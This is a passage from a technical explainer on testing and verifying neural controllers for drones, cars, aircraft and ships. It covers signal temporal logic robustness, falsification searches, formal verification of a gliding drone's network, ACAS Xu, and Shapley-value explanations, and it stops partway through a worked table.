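An automatic search needs a number that measures how close each flight came to a violation, so that it can choose riskier conditions for the next flight. For the clearance requirement, this number can be the smallest distance minus 1 metre. Signal temporal logic (STL) also provides a number for requirements with several conditions and deadlines. Researchers call this kind of search falsification because it looks for a run that makes the requirement false.

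### Requirements as formulas

An STL formula is built from predicates, which are inequalities about measured quantities, such as d ≥ 1, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. "Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (written →) combine them. Three operators add time:

- "always (a to b): φ" means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- "eventually (a to b): φ" means that φ holds at one or more moments in that period.
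- "φ until (a to b) ψ" means that ψ becomes true at some moment in that period and φ holds up to then.

Research papers usually abbreviate these operators to G, F and U. Without time bounds, an operator covers the rest of the run. For a 15-second flight, the clearance requirement becomes

always (0 to 15 s): d ≥ 1

and the return requirement becomes

always: (mode = mission and charge < 20) → eventually (0 to 2 s): mode = return

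As with the earlier state machine, a single reading below 20 is enough to trigger the requirement. Without the condition "mode = mission", a perfect flight would fail, because the formula would require return mode within 2 seconds of every moment when the charge is low, including moments after the quadrotor has flown home, landed and left return mode.

"Until" suits requirements about order. For example, "height ≥ 5 until (0 to 60 s) pad distance ≤ 0.5" means the quadrotor must reach the landing pad within a minute and stay at least 5 metres up on the way.

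### Calculating the robustness value

Baras and colleagues used robustness values to judge the paths that their robots had driven. A program calculates such a value from the innermost part of the formula outwards, with one rule for each operator:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | The value of h at time t |
| not φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
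| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| always (a to b): φ | The smallest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually (a to b): φ | The largest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until (a to b) ψ | For each moment from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value so far; the result is the largest of these |

Suppose a quadrotor must always keep its distance d from the pillar at or above 1 metre, and four successive readings of d are 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.5 metres. The predicate d ≥ 1 is the same as d − 1 ≥ 0, so its robustness values are 2.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest, so the robustness of the whole flight is 0.2, and the quadrotor met the requirement with 20 centimetres to spare. If the third distance were 0.7 metres, the robustness would be −0.3, even though the other three readings satisfy the predicate.

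Violations of the return requirement are harder to search for. "If φ then ψ" is the same as "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of φ's negated value and ψ's value. A statement about the mode counts as 1 when true and −1 when false. If the lowest charge during the mission is 35 per cent, the robustness is 15, and a search can reduce it by draining the battery. But when the charge reads 19 per cent in mission mode, the robustness is 1 if return mode follows in time and −1 if it doesn't. A delay of 0.1 seconds gives the same robustness as one of 1.9 seconds, so the robustness doesn't show whether the search is approaching the deadline. A tester can fix this by recording the delay as a separate quantity and using 2 minus the delay as the robustness.

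Falsification then becomes a search for the test conditions that minimise robustness, and the search stops if robustness falls below zero. The "smallest" and "largest" rules produce sudden changes of slope, so most tools use methods that need no derivatives. One of these, simulated annealing, makes a small random change to the current conditions, runs the simulation and keeps the change if robustness falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises robustness, more often early in the search than late. This helps it leave regions where every small change raises robustness.

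### Covering arrays for a car with neural perception

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) applied an existing falsification tool for control systems to a simulated car that relied on a neural network. The tool itself had no learned components. The car's network detected vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and conventional software decided when to brake or steer.

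Many of the test conditions were choices from a list, such as the models and colours of five other cars, the colours of a pedestrian's clothes and whether there was fog. Simulated annealing does not suit such choices well, because there is no small step from one car model to another. The choices matter because the network's errors depended on combinations of them. In an example from Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, the network detected a car and the pedestrian beside it when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue. When the car and trousers were white, it missed the car, and with a different model of white car it missed the pedestrian instead.

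The researchers therefore used a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters, or for any three or more if the tester can afford it. For a quadrotor, a covering array for pairs might look like this:

| Test | Pillar | Light | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brick | Day | None |
| 2 | Brick | Dusk | 200 g |
| 3 | Glass | Day | 200 g |
| 4 | Glass | Dusk | None |

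Testing all combinations would take eight tests, but these four include every pair of values, such as glass at dusk. They would miss a fault that occurs only with a glass pillar, dusk and a payload together. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. In the 2018 study, 16 parameters had about 31 billion combinations, and 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs. Tuncali and colleagues cite evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90 per cent of software failures, but this may not hold for neural networks.

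The simple controller made collisions easy to find, so the researchers looked for "glancing" cases, with robustness close to zero, where the car barely misses something or hits it at very low speed. These cases show designers where safe behaviour ends. The researchers ran 20 trials of 200 simulations with each of three methods. On average, the best method was to run the 47 covering-array tests first, then use simulated annealing to vary the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of two cars. Following the same 47 tests with random variation came second, and purely random testing came last.

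### Five requirements and three driving scenarios

In 2019 Tuncali and colleagues added radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and wrote five requirements in STL:

| Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The car does not collide with anything | The whole car |
| A sensor detects each visible object within a set time | One sensor or the combined sensors |
| The estimated position of an object does not stay wrong for too long | One sensor or the combined sensors |
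| A collision does not follow shortly after a sensing error | The link between sensing and safety |
| The car does not brake hard without reason or too often | The whole car |

The detection requirement has the same structure as the return requirement. If an object is visible but not detected, then within a set time the sensor must detect it or the object must disappear from view.

The requirement that links sensing errors to collisions addresses a problem with the first requirement. If a program can steer another vehicle freely, it can make that vehicle ram the car, and no controller could prevent that. Counting only collisions that follow a sensing error removes many of these cases, although the timing does not prove that the error caused the collision.

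In the first scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. A covering array of 195 tests produced 67 collisions, 65 violations of the detection requirement and 67 violations of the linking requirement. Simulated annealing then started from tests that the car had passed narrowly. With 300 more simulations for each requirement, it found 5 more collisions, 8 more detection violations and 12 more linking violations. The yield was low, but these starting points were harder, and Tuncali and colleagues did not run a random search from them for comparison. Some collisions may also have been very hard to avoid. At the top speed of 30 metres per second, the car was 42 metres away when the pedestrian was directly ahead, and stopping from that speed at 8 metres per second squared takes 56 metres.

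In the second scenario, the car turns left while another car runs a red light. The search found a collision on the 58th simulation. A sensing error had made the car misjudge the other vehicle's position, so it did not predict the collision and braked too late. In the third, two cars turn left across each other's path at a junction. A collision was unlikely, so the researchers searched for needless braking instead. On the 232nd simulation, the car released its brakes after hard braking three times in 0.4 seconds. These results demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about production cars, because Tuncali and colleagues deliberately kept the driving software simple.

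### Applying the search to a learned flight controller

To test a neural navigation policy, a tester could replace the car with a quadrotor and the junction with a pillar. Each test would then proceed as follows:

1. The search program chooses the conditions.
2. The simulator calculates what the sensors would measure, adds noise and delay, and passes the result to the policy.
3. The policy returns a command. The simulator applies it together with the wind and calculates where the quadrotor moves.
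4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the flight ends, which closes the loop: each command changes what the policy senses next.
5. A monitor calculates the robustness from the true distances, and the search program uses it to choose the next conditions.

A covering array can supply values for the pillar's material, the light and the payload. Simulated annealing can then vary the wind's speed and direction, the sensor noise, the pillar's position and the quadrotor's starting position, speed and tilt. The requirement should determine the allowed ranges, as it should have determined the wind limit for the delivery drone in the forest. The starting state also has to be safe, because a flight that begins half a metre from the pillar violates the requirement whatever the policy does.

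An invented search might look like this:

| Flight | Wind from the left | Pillar's distance right of the direct line | Closest approach | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.8 m | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 m/s | 0.1 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.7 m | −0.3 |

In flight 4, the pillar is almost straight ahead and the policy makes a much wider turn, so the robustness rises. The program goes back to the conditions of flight 3, increases the wind and finds a violation.

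A quadrotor that only hovers would pass all of these tests. To prevent this, the tester can add "and eventually (0 to 15 s): g ≤ 0.5", where g is the distance to the goal. Hovering 20 metres away then gives a robustness of −19.5. However, "and" takes the smaller value, so the robustness reflects only one part of the formula. If a flight clears the pillar with 0.2 metres to spare and reaches the goal with 0.05 metres to spare, the robustness is 0.05, which doesn't show how close the flight came to the pillar. It is simpler to search for violations of the two requirements separately.

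Quadrotor simulators can already vary many of these conditions. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) builds on *RotorPy* and covers wind, payload, rotor faults and delay. It also automatically increases the payload to test how well a controller performs.

For a learned attitude controller, the formulas concern angles and rotation rates instead of distances. "Eventually (0 to 0.5 s): always (0 to 1 s): error ≤ 2 degrees" would mean that the quadrotor settles within half a second and stays settled for a second. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, used STL to measure the performance of neural attitude controllers on a simulated Crazyflie. They compared more than 16,000 combinations of training settings. They also simulated wind gusts and a motor with up to 20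 per cent less maximum power, and reported that the controllers had some built-in robustness to both. A falsification tool could minimise the same kind of STL performance measure to find the gusts and motor faults that a controller handles worst.

### Language models as the search program

Most falsification tools treat the test conditions as unnamed numbers. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) instead give a language model the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of earlier simulations, and the moment that determined the robustness. For the clearance requirement, this would be the moment of closest approach.

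One of the systems under test was a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the start followed by none gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness of −0.2, which violates the requirement. The language model found a violation on its first attempt in all ten runs, presumably because the word "throttle" makes the answer easy to guess. Random search found none, although it could use up to 1,500 simulations per run.

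Across 21 requirements for five simulated systems, including an F-16 fighter, the language model was the best method or tied for best on 14. It did worse on neural controllers. Of the four requirements that involved them, it found violations in every run for only one. For another, it succeeded in one run out of ten, while random search succeeded in all ten after an average of 39 simulations. The language model's limit of 100 simulations per run explains little of this, because the best conventional tool needed fewer than 50 on average for each of the three requirements on which the language model sometimes failed.

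A language model can guess from the names of the inputs that wind blowing towards the pillar is dangerous, but those names contain no information about where a particular neural policy is weak. The experiments used gpt-5-mini, a small model that newer ones outperform, so a current model might do better. For now, it makes sense to use a language model for the first few tests and a conventional search after that.

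### Training on the violations

Engineers can also use the violations a search finds to improve a policy. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* with a neural policy that controlled simulated ships and had to follow the international rules on giving way. If another ship is on a collision course for a minute in a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter, the policy's ship must turn by at least 20 degrees and leave the collision course within a few minutes.

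A ship that never meets another one satisfies this requirement vacuously, just as a flight with a full battery satisfies the return requirement. Müller and colleagues therefore searched in two stages, first trying to bring about an encounter and then trying to make the policy break the rule. The search steers the other ship, which must follow the rules itself. They also converted all robustness values to approximate times in seconds to make distances, angles and speeds easier to compare.

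In each round of training, the search produced 16 new scenarios, using up to 320 simulations for each. The researchers tried three search methods and compared the resulting policies with one trained on random scenarios:

| Result | Trained on random scenarios | Trained with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule when it applied, random scenarios | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Reached the goal, random scenarios | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
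| Followed the rule when it applied, difficult scenarios | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The difficult scenarios came from the falsification training, which gave the policies trained that way an advantage. The random scenarios are stronger evidence, because they resembled the other policy's training and the falsification-trained policies still followed the rule more often. However, the falsification-trained policies reached their goal much less often. A drone trained only on violations of the clearance requirement could likewise become too cautious, so the search should also produce scenarios in which the drone fails to reach its goal. The final tests should use new scenarios, because a policy may have learned to handle only the violations it trained on.

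### Correcting a policy while it flies

STL can also help prevent violations during flight. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a neural network to control the throttle of a simulated F-16. The simulation tracked only airspeed and engine power. The basic requirement was that the airspeed stay within 5 per cent of its target for the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run.

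Beirami and Islam added a shield, a program that can override the network's throttle command. The shield predicts a range for the airspeed over the next six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and searches for a throttle setting that keeps the robustness positive even at the worst speed in that range. Conformal prediction, which Baras and colleagues used for their object detector, sets the width of the range. The range should contain the true airspeed one step ahead at least 70 per cent of the time.

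The hardest test combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delay and a sudden change of target speed. It also narrowed the permitted error to 2 per cent for the last 5 seconds. The network alone met the requirement in 12 of 20 runs. It succeeded in 15 with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could change, and in 19 with the conformal shield. The improvement from 12 to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 15 and 19 could be.

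The result does not guarantee a 95 per cent success rate, because the 70 per cent figure applies to single predictions and Beirami and Islam calibrated it under normal conditions, not those of the hardest test. The shield also slowed the aircraft's response. After a change of target speed in normal conditions, the airspeed took 6.3 seconds to settle with the shield and 2.3 seconds without it. The shield can introduce problems of its own, so a tester has to search for violations by the policy and shield together.

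### Translating instructions into formulas

Few drone operators can write STL. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to translate plain-English instructions into STL formulas, first on 20,000 examples with written reasoning steps and then with reinforcement learning. On 4,000 other examples, the model produced exactly the expected formula 98.0 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent before this training. A conventional optimiser then planned a path that satisfied the formula. In an outdoor test, a quadrotor visited three search areas within 60 seconds and avoided five no-fly zones.

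Ping and colleagues used the formulas to plan flights, but a tester could use the same translations as oracles after checking them. In one published example, the drone must reach a goal and visit one of two intermediate targets "along the way". The formula requires the drone to reach the goal and visit a target but doesn't specify the order, so a drone that flew to the goal first would pass if it visited a target afterwards. The condition "not at the goal until at one of the targets" would express the order correctly.

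If no path can satisfy a formula, the system relaxes part of it, but never the safety constraints. In one simulation, it extended a deadline from 20 to 30 seconds because an obstacle blocked the direct route. This is sensible for planning, but relaxing a requirement automatically during testing could turn a failure into a pass. The check for impossible formulas would still be useful, for example to reject a test in which the only way to the goal is too narrow.

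People also misread formulas. *STL* (2023) studies how well people can judge a system's behaviour from such specifications. It concludes that the specifications are not inherently easy to interpret and that experts are overconfident in interpreting them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines similar misunderstandings of linear temporal logic and warns that a tool will apply a misunderstood formula without safeguards.

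One remedy is to test the formula on a few invented flights that clearly satisfy or violate the requirement. For example, a flight that returns home and lands correctly would expose the missing "mode = mission" in the return requirement. The search itself often exposes formulas that are too strict, because someone will look at the reported violation and see a good flight. A formula that is too lenient is more dangerous because it produces no violation to examine.

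### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exist. The policy might fail only in a narrow range of wind speeds that the search never tried. Tuncali and colleagues point out that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether every run of such a system satisfies its requirement, although proofs are possible for some networks with simplified physics.

The result also depends on the simulator. Chambers and colleagues repeated only the tests that failed in simulation with a real drone, which cannot reveal violations that occur in real flight but not in the simulator.

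The best way to deal with missed violations is to estimate how often they occur. This requires flights under conditions drawn at random from those expected in operation, because the search is designed to pick unusual ones. If none of n random flights violates the requirement, the true violation rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For three hundred flights, that limit is 1 per cent. To show that fewer than one flight in a million violates the requirement, a tester would need about three million flights without a violation, which is feasible only in a fast simulator.

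A tester can also use robustness values to make a prediction about the next flight. Among 100 random flights, each is equally likely to have the lowest robustness, so the chance that the last one falls below all the others is at most 1 per cent. If the lowest value in the first 99 is 0.2, the tester can predict that the next flight will stay at least 1.2 metres from every obstacle. Such predictions are right at least 99 per cent of the time, even if nobody understands how the policy works.

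Both calculations assume that the randomly sampled conditions match those in operation and that the simulator is accurate. They also apply only to the tested policy. If engineers retrain it to remove a violation, the tester has to collect a new random sample.

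## Verifying the neural controller of a gliding drone

Falsification samples conditions one at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) attempted such proofs for a small simulated glider. The neural controller was the only learned part of either the glider or the verification tools.

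The drone's design copies the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, *Alsomitra macrocarpa*. The seed weighs about 0.3 grams but falls about as slowly as a dandelion seed. Gliders like this could carry weather or pollution sensors. The simulated glider is a plate 7 centimetres long with no motor, and it steers by shifting its centre of mass by less than a millimetre. The controller's output u is the position of the centre of mass as a fraction of the plate's length, between 0.181 and 0.193. Higher values pitch the nose down.

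Every half second, the network receives two velocities, the pitch rate, the pitch angle, the horizontal position x and the height y. The target path is the line y = −x, which drops one metre for every metre forward. The glider's height above the path is e = x + y, which is negative when the glider is below the path.

Kessler and colleagues trained the network to imitate a PID controller instead of using reinforcement learning. A PID controller is a conventional controller that reacts to the size, duration and rate of change of an error. The researchers tuned one, recorded 24 of its decisions in each of nine simulated flights, and trained the network to reproduce these 216 outputs. The network has hidden layers of six, four and one neurons, and 77 weights and biases in all.

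Ideally, they would have proved that from any starting state, after some time t₀, the glider always stays within a margin m of the path:

for every t ≥ t₀: |e(t)| ≤ m

No available tool could handle the full verification problem, because it combines complicated aerodynamics with unlimited time. Two easier tasks replaced it, one concerning the network alone and the other the closed loop for 20 seconds.

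### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose a controller has a single neuron, which receives the height above the path h and the pitch rate r, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

s = 2h − r − 0.8

u = 0.185 + 0.005 · max(0, s)

The property to prove is that u is at least 0.187 whenever h is between 0.5 and 1 and r is between 0 and 0.4. The smallest possible s combines the lowest h with the highest r, which gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2. The largest is 2 − 0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 1.2, and u lies between 0.185 and 0.191. The property is false because u is only 0.185 when h = 0.5 and r = 0.4. If the property applies only from h = 0.8 upwards, the smallest s is 0.4 and u is never below 0.187, so these two calculations prove the property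 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

With more neurons, the bounds become too wide. Let one neuron output a and another max(0, a − 0.5), with a between 0 and 1. Their separate ranges are 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, which bound their difference only between −0.5 and 1. The true range of the difference is 0 to 0.5, because both neurons depend on the same a. A verifier can find this range by considering separately the cases where the second neuron is zero and where it is positive. In each case the network is linear and easy to bound.

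Twenty undecided neurons could require about a million cases, so verifiers first try to settle most neurons by calculating tighter bounds. α,β-CROWN combines tighter bounds with case splitting and won the latest annual contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Kessler and colleagues used a different verifier, Marabou, and wrote their properties in the specification language Vehicle.

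### Five properties of the network

In the formulas below, θ is the pitch angle in radians, ω the pitch rate and v the velocity at right angles to the plate.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Far above the path, pitch down | e ≥ m → u ≥ 0.187 |
| 2. Far below the path, pitch up | e ≤ −m → u ≤ 0.187 |
| 3. Near the path at a suitable angle, give an intermediate output | −m ≤ e ≤ m and −0.786 ≤ θ ≤ −0.747 → 0.184 ≤ u ≤ 0.19 |
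| 4. Just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | 0 ≤ e ≤ m and ω ≤ −0.12 and v ≤ −0.3 → u ≤ 0.187 |
| 5. Small input changes cause small output changes | no input differs by more than ε → u differs by at most L/ε |

The first four properties each bound the output over a region of inputs. Because e is the sum of two inputs, these regions have slanted edges, which many verifiers cannot handle. The fifth concerns small regions around the training examples.

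Kessler and colleagues compared a conventionally trained network with networks trained in two other ways. Adversarial training searches around each training example for the input where the output changes most steeply, then penalises that steepness. Property-driven training turns a formula into a penalty. For "u ≥ 0.187", the penalty can be the amount by which u falls short of 0.187, measured at the worst input a search can find. The researchers tried two ways of translating formulas into penalties, DL2 and Gödel logic.

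For Property 1, the smallest margin at which a proof succeeded was 46 metres after conventional training, 30 after adversarial training or DL2, and 27 after training with Gödel logic. For Property 2, it was 42 metres for every network. Kessler and colleagues say that such wide margins are useless in practice. The property-driven networks were trained with a margin of only 2 metres.

The proofs at 46 and 42 metres probably establish nothing. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same glider, gives input ranges of 0.48 to 41.71 metres for x and −41.68 to 4.20 metres for y. Within these ranges, the glider can be at most 45.91 metres above the path and 41.20 metres below it. If Kessler and colleagues used the same ranges, no input satisfied the conditions "46 metres above" or "42 metres below", and any network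 would have passed.

Property 3 failed at every margin, while Property 4 held at every margin for every network. The second result is suspicious because a conventionally trained network in the companion paper, although larger, failed the same rule on every random sample. The companion paper defines "moving fast" as a forward speed of −0.3 metres per second or less, but lists forward speeds of 0.97 to 3.49. If the verified code contained the same error, no input could meet Property 4's condition either.

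Kessler and colleagues tested Property 5 with 16 combinations of ε and L. In ten of them the permitted change L/ε was 1 or more, which is the output's whole range if it is scaled like the inputs, and both networks scored 100 per cent. The other six were more informative:

| Input change ε | Permitted output change | Conventional training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
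| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | Timed out | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of training examples around which the property held. Adversarial training helped a little. It also made the network easier to verify, since verification timed out only for the conventionally trained network.

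Flinkow and colleagues tested their larger networks by sampling instead of proof. For Property 1 with a margin of 2 metres, DL2 raised the success rate on deliberately difficult inputs from 34 to 98 per cent. But the networks became worse at copying the PID controller. Training for a version of Property 5 raised the typical error from 3 per cent of the output's range to between 15 and 18 per cent.

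### Staying near the path

A network that outputs 0.187 whatever its inputs are would satisfy all five properties at every margin but be unable to steer. Its output satisfies both "at least 0.187" and "at most 0.187", lies between 0.184 and 0.19, and never changes. If the glider starts 4 metres above the path and this setting makes it descend parallel to the path, it stays 4 metres too high for the whole flight. If the setting makes it drop only 0.9 metres per metre forward, it is 8 metres too high after 40 metres.

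To rule this out, a proof has to include the physics. Kessler and colleagues used CORA, a tool that calculates, in small time steps, a set containing every state the glider could reach. The glider started between 1.43 and 4.29 metres above the path and had to be within 2 metres of it after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the adversarially trained network but not for the conventional one. The failed proof doesn't show that any flight would miss the target, because CORA's sets are larger than the true ones. Kessler and colleagues also caution that the two networks may differ in how well they copied the PID controller.

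The successful proof covers only a narrow range of starting heights, with the other five quantities fixed. With more variation, the calculated sets grew until the program crashed. Even for this narrow range, the researchers had to simplify the aerodynamic equations, divide the starting heights into smaller intervals and use steps of 0.01 seconds, and some calculations took more than 8 hours. The model was two-dimensional and left out turbulence. The researchers conclude that the training methods improve performance and robustness but are "limited in scope and usefulness", and they attribute these limits to the tools and the complexity of the glider's physics.

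### ACAS Xu and its lookup table

Much of the research on neural network verification uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Engineers had calculated the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because this is a lot of memory for an aircraft computer, researchers trained 45 networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

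The table makes properties easier to write, because engineers can look up what the system should do. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties. One states that if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching fast, the network's advisory is never "clear of conflict". They proved this for all 42 networks they checked. Their check of another property timed out. A third property was false for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable and the property itself was therefore wrong.

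Some of these proofs took days. By 2023, a neural network verification competition could set a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*).

The ten properties cover only part of the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks directly with the table. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that needed one.

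Boniol and colleagues also report that the table itself violates four of the ten properties. These violations are less damaging than they sound. Two concern the scores behind each advisory, which the researchers' encoding of the table does not store. The other two occur only after previous advisories that the original properties did not cover.

Proofs about single advisories also do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the closed loop under favorable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into about 1.3 million small sets and calculated backwards to find starting positions that could lead to them. Within a minute they found near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet at the same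 altitude. In one, the drone was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

To make the calculation possible, Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. They then proved that the drone avoids collisions if it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies only to the networks with rounded inputs.

### Which policies can be verified

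Network size is often not the main obstacle to verification. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and biases, more than six times as many as the policy that Eschmann and colleagues flew on ten quadrotors, and the 2025 competition included image classifiers. But the checks on these networks cover the network alone, often for small changes to a single image.

Closed-loop proofs are far more limited. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main approaches. Tools that calculate reachable sets, such as CORA, need an accurate, deterministic model of the vehicle. Researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors, simplified cars and point masses that respond directly to acceleration commands.

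Another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, finds the states from which even the worst disturbance cannot force a collision. Its traditional form uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 values for each variable, the glider's six variables would need 64 million grid points, and a quadrotor model with 12 variables would need about 4 quadrillion. Neural networks can approximate the solution without a grid, but the approximation may be wrong.

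A barrier function can be used to prove safety without calculating every reachable state. It assigns a number to each state, negative for the safe ones, and the proof shows that the vehicle can never move from a state with a negative number to one with a positive number. Researchers often train a neural network to serve as this function, then have to verify that network too. This approach suits the clearance requirement, under which something must never happen, better than the return requirement, which has a deadline. A decision tree can be easier to verify than a neural policy because its comparisons already divide the inputs into simple regions.

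For larger policies on real robots, Manganaris and colleagues find that monitoring during operation is more practical, although it cannot show beforehand that the policy is safe.

### From counterexample to test case

When a proof fails, the verifier may return a specific input that violates the property. For the single neuron above, this gives a complete test case in which h is 0.5, r is 0.4, and the output must be at least 0.187. The neuron outputs 0.185, so the test fails.

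When a verifier reports a counterexample, a tester should first run the real network on that input, since rounding errors can make the verifier's result wrong. Similarly, the 2025 competition counts a reported violation only if the organisers can reproduce it. In *Reluplex*, a counterexample showed that one network could command the wrong turn when the other aircraft was at a very different altitude. The network's output differed from the lookup table's on that input, so Katz and colleagues concluded that the network needed retraining. Boniol and colleagues later found that the table satisfies the property the network violated, which confirms that the fault was in the network.

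The tester next needs to check whether the glider can ever be in that state, because a verifier treats the glider's six inputs as independent and may combine a position and a speed that never occur together in flight. The tester can simulate flights that might lead to the state. If one does, the simulation should continue, and the verdict should depend on whether the glider stays near its path, since a single odd output may do no harm if the next one, half a second later, corrects it.

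Closed-loop counterexamples need less work because they already include a starting state and the events that follow. Bak and Tran replayed theirs on the original networks without rounding, starting from the middle of each unsafe region, where small numerical errors matter least. If the replay was safe, they refined the grid and tried again. Random testing would rarely have found some of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions.

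After retraining, the verifier has to check the whole region again, not only the saved counterexample.

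## Explaining a quadrotor's learned obstacle avoidance

A counterexample identifies an input on which a policy fails, but not which part of that input the policy responded to. If a quadrotor flies too close to a pillar, its policy may have missed the pillar, or the goal may have influenced the steering so strongly that the pillar made little difference. An engineer would look for further failures in different places depending on the cause. Explanation methods try to distinguish these causes by calculating how much each part of the input contributed to a command.

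*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) was an early attempt to explain a quadrotor's learned obstacle avoidance. A journal version, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning* (He, Aouf and Song, 2021), reports more flights and some different figures. Nothing in the quadrotor or the explanation method was learned except the policy.

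### The policy and its training

The policy is a navigation controller. Ten times a second, it receives a depth image and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the angle between the quadrotor's heading and the goal, the horizontal and vertical speeds, and the turn rate. It returns a forward speed, a climb speed and a turn rate, and a conventional controller carries out these commands. The policy has no memory, so each command depends only on the current input.

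He and colleagues trained the policy in a simulated square, 200 metres on each side and scattered with stones. Each flight starts in the centre, with the goal 70 metres away in a random direction. It ends when the quadrotor comes within 2 metres of the goal or crashes, and coming closer than 1 metre to an obstacle counts as a crash. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10. At every other step, the reward is the progress towards the goal in metres minus several penalties, limited to between −1 and 1. The penalty for obstacles is a weight multiplied by

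(5 − d) / (5 − 1)

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. The fraction is 0 at 5 metres, 0.5 at 3 metres and 1 at the crash limit. That limit happens to match the clearance requirement, although the reward still lets the policy trade distance from obstacles for progress. The published formula has no separate penalty for a crash, which only ends the flight and with it the chance of further reward.

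The training algorithm, Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), trains the policy together with two networks that estimate the future reward of each possible command. A single network tends to overestimate the reward of some commands, and the policy then learns to favour those commands. TD3 therefore trains both networks towards the lower of their two estimates. It also adds a little noise to the commands it evaluates, so that an overestimate limited to a narrow range of commands has less effect, and updates the policy less often than the two networks. After 200,000 steps, or about 1,000 flights, the policy reached the goal in about 75 per cent of simulated flights. The journal version gives about 80 per cent.

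### Calculating Shapley values by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To explain a policy, researchers treat its inputs as the players and its command as the payoff.

Suppose a hypothetical policy has two inputs, the goal's direction and the depth image. The goal is 20 degrees to the right and a pillar stands ahead. The calculation needs a neutral reference for each input, here a goal straight ahead and an empty image. It also needs the policy's command for each combination of actual and reference inputs. Negative numbers mean a left turn.

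| Goal | Depth image | Turn command |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead (reference) | Empty (reference) | 0°/s |
| 20° to the right | Empty (reference) | 10°/s |
| Straight ahead (reference) | Pillar | −20°/s |
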